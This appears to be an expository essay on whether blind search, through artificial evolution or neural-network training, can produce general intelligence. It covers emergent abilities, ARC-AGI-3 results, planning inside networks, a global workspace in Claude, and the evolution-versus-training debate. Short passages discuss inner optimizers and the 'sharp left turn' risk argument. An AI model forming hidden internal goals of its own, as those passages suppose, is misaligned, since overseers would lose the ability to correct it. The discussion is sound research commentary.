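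Tricks like this show that blind search can find solutions its designer never considered. They are still far simpler than a mind, and there are at least three possible reasons why artificial evolution has produced nothing more complex: too little computation, environments that are too simple, or a real barrier to evolving intelligence.

The shortage of computation is enormous. Each population in the main Avida experiment tried about 12 million variants, whereas Baum roughly estimates that at least 10^30 creatures have lived on Earth. Ray's longest run executed 2.86 billion instructions, about as many as one of the programs in *Computational Life* executes every second. We should therefore not expect these experiments to have produced general intelligence, even if it evolves easily. If they had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing it when no barrier prevents it from evolving, their failure multiplies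 the odds that such a barrier exists by only about 1.001.

But more computation would probably not have been enough. Most of these worlds stopped producing anything new while the computer was still running, and the Avida populations that were rewarded only for EQU tried more variants than the others and still never evolved it. That experiment is the best evidence that the environment was the problem, because the researchers changed only the rewards. The two explanations are connected, since a richer world takes more computation to simulate.

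There could also be a real barrier, such as the single hard step in the evolution of brains that the evidence from Earth allows. Experiments in artificial evolution have not tested this, because blind variation in a computer has never come close to producing a creature with a crow's abilities. To test for such a barrier, researchers would need simulated worlds in which animal-like intelligence evolves repeatedly. If it always stopped short of the human level, no matter how much computation they added or how they varied the environment, that would be strong evidence of a barrier.

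## What trained neural networks show

Unlike artificial evolution, gradient descent has produced networks that write programs, solve mathematics problems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, without a programmer specifying how. If such a network has general intelligence, it is the second known case, after evolution, of a search producing it, and the first that people could watch and repeat. How strongly these networks support the evolutionary argument depends on how general their abilities are, how much of their design people supplied, and how much they learned from text written by evolved minds.

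### Abilities that nobody specified

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is

−ln(the probability it gave to the token that actually came next)

Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce this loss slightly, then repeats with more text. Suppose the text contains "17 × 23 = 391". A network that predicts only that a three-digit number follows gives 391 a probability of about 1 in 900, for a total loss of 6.8, whereas one that can multiply gives it a probability close to 1, for a loss near zero. Training therefore favours weights that can multiply, even though nobody set multiplication as a goal.

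A network can reduce its loss on multiplication equally well by learning a method or by memorising the answers. There are 8,100 problems that multiply two two-digit numbers and 810,000 that multiply two three-digit numbers, so a method soon takes up less of the network than a list of answers.

People still make many choices. Engineers chose the *transformer*, the layout behind most language models, in which components called attention heads select which earlier tokens to draw information from. They also choose the network's size, the text it trains on and the loss function. Training on this text is called *pretraining*. The model then goes through *post-training*, in which people write sample answers, rate the model's outputs or set it tasks, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Companies now train models deliberately on programming and mathematics, so skill in those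 subjects is no longer a by-product, even though nobody specifies how the network should do the work.

Models that have only been pretrained are better examples of abilities that nobody specified. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was trained only to predict text, yet it could translate sentences, unscramble words and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples.

### Whether the abilities arrive by luck

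In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed many abilities that were absent from smaller language models and present in larger ones, and called them *emergent*. For example, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost all short sums wrong, but accuracy rose sharply in the version with 13 billion weights. If abilities do appear this suddenly, a language model might need several lucky leaps to become generally intelligent.

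Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^5. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit, the sudden jumps largely turned into smooth improvement.

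Later experiments found that some jumps are real, but that chance affects when they happen. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) compared networks that differed only in their random *seed*, which sets details such as the starting weights. On some tasks, networks of the same size split into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not, even under a score that gives partial credit. Larger networks were more likely to succeed. Suppose 20% of small networks, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones learn a task. Someone who trains one network of each size may well see two failures and then a success, and conclude that the ability requires a large network, even though the chance of success rises steadily with size.

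*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a network when an ability appears. The study used language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten models of each size, each trained from a different random seed. One task was to continue a list of numbers that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned it, and the others learned it at unpredictable points in training. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

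The ability appeared when several attention heads began to select the right earlier tokens. The researchers took a version of the model from just before this happened and forced 16 of its heads to use the selections from a version just after. The earlier version could then do most of what the later one could.

To find out why such selections are hard to learn, they trained a small transformer on strings of 16 random bits. Each bit of the answer depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. A network that has found two of the three does no better than one that has found none, because two bits alone give no information about the answer. Gradient descent therefore faces much the same problem as the Avida populations rewarded only for EQU. The network made no progress for long periods and then improved suddenly. Networks failed on 32-bit strings when the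 answers depended on a moderate share of the bits. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right bits in the 16-bit task, the network learned it almost at once.

Trained networks can therefore face something like a hard step, but researchers can rerun the training, count the failures and change the design. Baherwani and colleagues found that another kind of network, MLP-Mixer, was about ten times better at learning the right pattern in one such task. Luck also mattered less in larger models. However, as with the yeast, ten successes out of ten show only that the chance of success is probably above 69%.

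A good score for predicting text doesn't guarantee particular abilities either. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that this score often indicates what a model can do, but may not when the test material differs from the training material. Two models that predicted text equally well had very different abilities.

### Games without instructions

Many tests of language models are hard to interpret because similar questions may have appeared in the training text. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to avoid this in March 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 newly made video games. Players get no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all of the games. On each level, an AI's score is

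(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human action count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that solved every level but took four times as many actions would score about 6%, so a low score can mean either slow learning or failure.

The Decoder reported a best score of 0.37% at the release. The foundation changed this to 0.50% in an April revision of its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

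Astra also scored 99.9%, but with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a game. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long records. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, because both models earned those scores with the Standard harness.

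The higher figure may be more relevant for comparing Astra with people, since people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also contains no strategy for any particular game. Such strategies can be very misleading. In tests with Duke University, an earlier model with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

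The result is strong evidence that Astra can learn unfamiliar things, at least within this kind of game. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world. It does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence.

Developers may also have trained recent models for this kind of test. Anthropic already knew the format when it built Opus 5, and The Decoder notes that the company could have used similar puzzles without using the actual games. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that earlier versions of the test became vulnerable to this sort of preparation. The private games still require a model to discover specific rules it has not seen, but they are less unfamiliar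 if its training included many games of the same type.

### What the models inherit from people

The main objection to treating language models as a second origin of intelligence is that they learn from a record of human thought, whereas octopuses evolved nearly all of their intelligence separately from ours. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens of text. At four bytes per token, that is 60 trillion bytes, or 80,000 times as much as a human genome can hold.

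Language models therefore can't show how easily intelligence evolves, because they learn from human writing, and nothing like it exists before intelligence does. Engineers can use that writing, so the objection is much weaker against the claim that they can build machine minds. People also learn from earlier generations, but humanity as a whole built up its own knowledge, and no machine has yet done that without starting from ours.

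Learning from human text also requires more than copying it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a language model to someone shut in a box who must predict conversations between aliens after seeing trillions of examples. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that this takes some form of intelligence, but not necessarily the aliens' kind, just as a person can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

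Systems that learn without human examples are a better test of the objection. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess), a procedure for looking ahead, and a network with random weights. It played against itself, and gradient descent trained the network to predict which moves the look-ahead procedure would favour and who would win. Within a day of training, it played all three games at a superhuman level. So a network can surpass people at a difficult mental task without learning from their play. But AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, and it learned from perfect simulations of games with unambiguous winners.

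In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a pretrained language model and rewarded it for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems. This stage of training included no worked solutions. The resulting model, R1-Zero, began to write longer chains of reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Later that year, researchers introduced Absolute Zero, a system that did not need people to write the problems. A single model invented small programming puzzles and tried to solve them, while a computer ran the code to check its answers. The model received no reward for inventing puzzles it always or never solved, and otherwise received more for harder ones, so the puzzles could become more difficult as it improved.

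But both R1-Zero and Absolute Zero started from models that had already learned from enormous amounts of human text. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that, given enough attempts, pretrained models could solve at least as many problems as versions with this extra training. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Further training might raise its success rate on a single attempt to 80% without giving it a new ability. This finding may not hold for the models of 2026, since companies have put much more effort into such training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes models that first learn to carry out procedures during such training and then learn to plan a strategy.

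Some learning from context can arise without any human text. Baherwani and colleagues also trained networks on rows of coloured cells that change according to a fixed rule. When the data came from several rules, the network had to infer which rule applied from the earlier rows. Networks either solved such tasks or made no progress, depending partly on the length of the context. The agents in XLand also learned without human text, and could work out new tasks in a few attempts.

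So far, however, systems that learned without human data have had narrow abilities, and the broadly capable ones were all first trained on human text. This could mean that general intelligence is very hard to reach without human text, or only that simulated rooms and board games offer far less to learn about than the internet does.

### Learning and planning inside the network

Evolution produced brains that can learn and plan. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training a neural network might similarly produce an *inner optimizer*, a network that searches through possible actions or plans and chooses those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They expected this to be more likely when a network must handle many different situations, because one method of planning can take up less room than a separate response for each situation.

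Learning from examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 did, is a limited version of this. The network's weights stay the same, but its answers improve as it reads more examples. Baherwani and colleagues found two kinds of attention head that help with the simplest case, continuing a repeated list. One looks at the previous token, and the other finds what followed the current token when it appeared earlier. In experiments published in 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues found that small transformers could fit a line to examples in a prompt by a process close to gradient descent. Training by gradient descent had produced networks that carried out a form of gradient descent themselves. Other researchers doubt that large language models learn from prompts this way.

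There is also evidence that trained networks can plan. Erik Jenner and colleagues reported in 2024 that the network in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, represents its likely moves two turns ahead before it chooses the next one. Nobody had programmed it to do this, although people had trained it to match the choices of a program that looks ahead. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, without imitating such a program. They found that it formed plans internally and changed them when they would not work. Its designers had built it to process information in loops, which probably made planning easier to learn.

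These networks plan towards the goal that people rewarded, in games simple enough to simulate perfectly. Humans can also choose goals unrelated to leaving descendants, such as proving a theorem. The experiments therefore show that training can produce a planner inside the system being optimised, as evolution did, but not that it can produce one with broad goals of its own.

### A workspace in a language model

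*Global workspace theory* is an influential account of how some information in the brain becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning. According to the theory, many specialised systems work in parallel outside awareness, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace where many of these systems can use it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

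They began by asking which patterns of activity inside the network could lead it to produce a given word. A transformer processes text through a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in activity there would affect activity in the last layer, then averaged this over a thousand prompts:

*J* = average of ∂(activity in the last layer) / ∂(activity in this layer)

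Averaging separates a pattern's general tendency to lead to a word from its effect in one sentence. The researchers could then read the patterns as words, even when none of those words appeared in the model's output. They call the collection of patterns the *J-space*, after the Jacobian, the mathematical term for a table of such effects.

The researchers then changed the patterns to find out whether the model used them. In one test, Claude had to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through the network, though the word was not in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered four questions. It gave China's capital, language, continent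 and currency, so four separate processes had used the same information.

According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), under 10% of Claude's network activity belongs to the J-space, which can hold only a few dozen concepts at once. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning problems fell almost to zero.

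Nobody designed this workspace, and it is already present after pretraining, before people train the model to act as an assistant. Anthropic concludes that a workspace appears to be a general solution to certain problems. That would resemble the convergence between bird and mammal brains.

The case for convergence is weaker here because the model learned from the writing of people whose brains may have such a workspace. People often write down an intermediate conclusion and then use it for something else, and a network may need something like a workspace to predict that text. On the other hand, the text doesn't show how the writers' brains are organised, so the network must have developed its own way to organise the work. Finding a workspace in a system trained without human data would be stronger evidence that it is a general solution.

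Claude's workspace also differs from the one neuroscientists describe. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate through the same circuits, whereas Claude's operates during a single pass through the layers. Claude's workspace also contains almost nothing but words, while people can hold images, sounds and planned movements in mind as well. The method can directly detect only concepts that correspond to a single token.

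Anthropic was studying its own models, but the finding has had some outside scrutiny. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated part of it in a model with public weights and contributed to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory of the brain, wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They discussed the findings with one of Anthropic's researchers over several rounds, and the team changed its report partly in response to their questions.

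The tests concern *access consciousness*, which means information is available for report, reasoning and the control of action. They do not show that Claude has experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether anything with access consciousness must also feel something. Anthropic says its experiments do not answer that question, and that perhaps no scientific experiment could.

### Whether training resembles evolution

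Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, thinks comparisons between AI training and human evolution are seriously misleading. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) responds to the idea that AI systems might suddenly become far more capable, as humans did when they developed civilisation. Pope argues that the jump in human capability had a cause that AI training lacks.

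Evolution changes genomes, but each brain must then learn nearly everything from scratch. Pope conservatively assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Most animals lose all of this learning when they die, and only a small change in the population's genes remains. Humans pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. In AI training, gradient descent changes the network itself and the network keeps what it learns, so there is no similar store of wasted learning that a new system could suddenly exploit.

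Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be extremely dangerous and draw different lessons from evolution, but they agree that the difference between natural selection and gradient descent matters. Natural selection could shape a brain only through a small genome, whereas gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of weights with each batch of text. Gradient descent can therefore store a huge number of detailed patterns that would never fit in a genome. But it works within a layout that engineers have fixed, while natural selection can also find new ways to build an organism.

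Their supplement suggests that this may explain why the language models of 2024 seemed shallower than people, though they call this a wild guess and note that later models seemed less shallow. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 126 layers, each with about four operations in sequence, so it can perform only about 500 steps in a row before it produces a token. Models can continue a calculation past this limit by writing down intermediate results.

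Critics of Pope reply that explaining one difference does not make everything else about evolution irrelevant. If humans had developed technology steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably have expected slower progress from machines, so the actual history must be at least some evidence about how fast machines might progress. Pope's account of animals is also too simple. Crows pass on ways of using tools but have no civilisation, so the ability to pass on knowledge doesn't by itself explain the human jump. How much each generation keeps also matters, as the earlier calculation of accumulated knowledge showed.

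Researchers also disagree about which part of AI development corresponds to evolution. Steven Byrnes, answering a question in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023), says that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, which then runs within a lifetime. On that view, researchers' search for better network architectures and training methods is the closest counterpart to evolution, and training corresponds to a childhood. Byrnes contrasts this with a view he associates with Steven Pinker, that evolution designed more of the mind and learning within a lifetime matters less. On that second view, training has to do more of what evolution did.

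A third comparison treats training as evolution and learning within a prompt as a lifetime. This fits Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 better than Pope's description does. Astra worked out each game's rules from its own actions, without any change to its weights. If future systems could keep and combine what they learn within a prompt, they might gain something like culture, though companies can already add records of successful attempts to later training.

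In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about these disagreements, one character says that human evolution is the only known example of an outer search producing an inner general intelligence. The other character replies that we can learn little from evolution about how a trained network works. Both can be right. Pope's argument counts mainly against using evolution to predict how fast AI will improve or what it will value. The argument that machine minds are possible requires much less similarity between evolution and training, because it depends only on whether a feasible search can reach general intelligence.

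Where a hard step might be still depends on the comparison. If the hard step was evolving a brain that could learn almost anything, its counterpart in AI was the work of the people who designed the networks and their training. They had brains to study and could test an idea in days, so their success may show that the step was easy for engineers without showing that it was easy for natural selection. If the hard step came later, when capable learners began to accumulate knowledge that no individual could discover alone, language models have not yet had to take it from the beginning, because they were trained on knowledge people had already accumulated.
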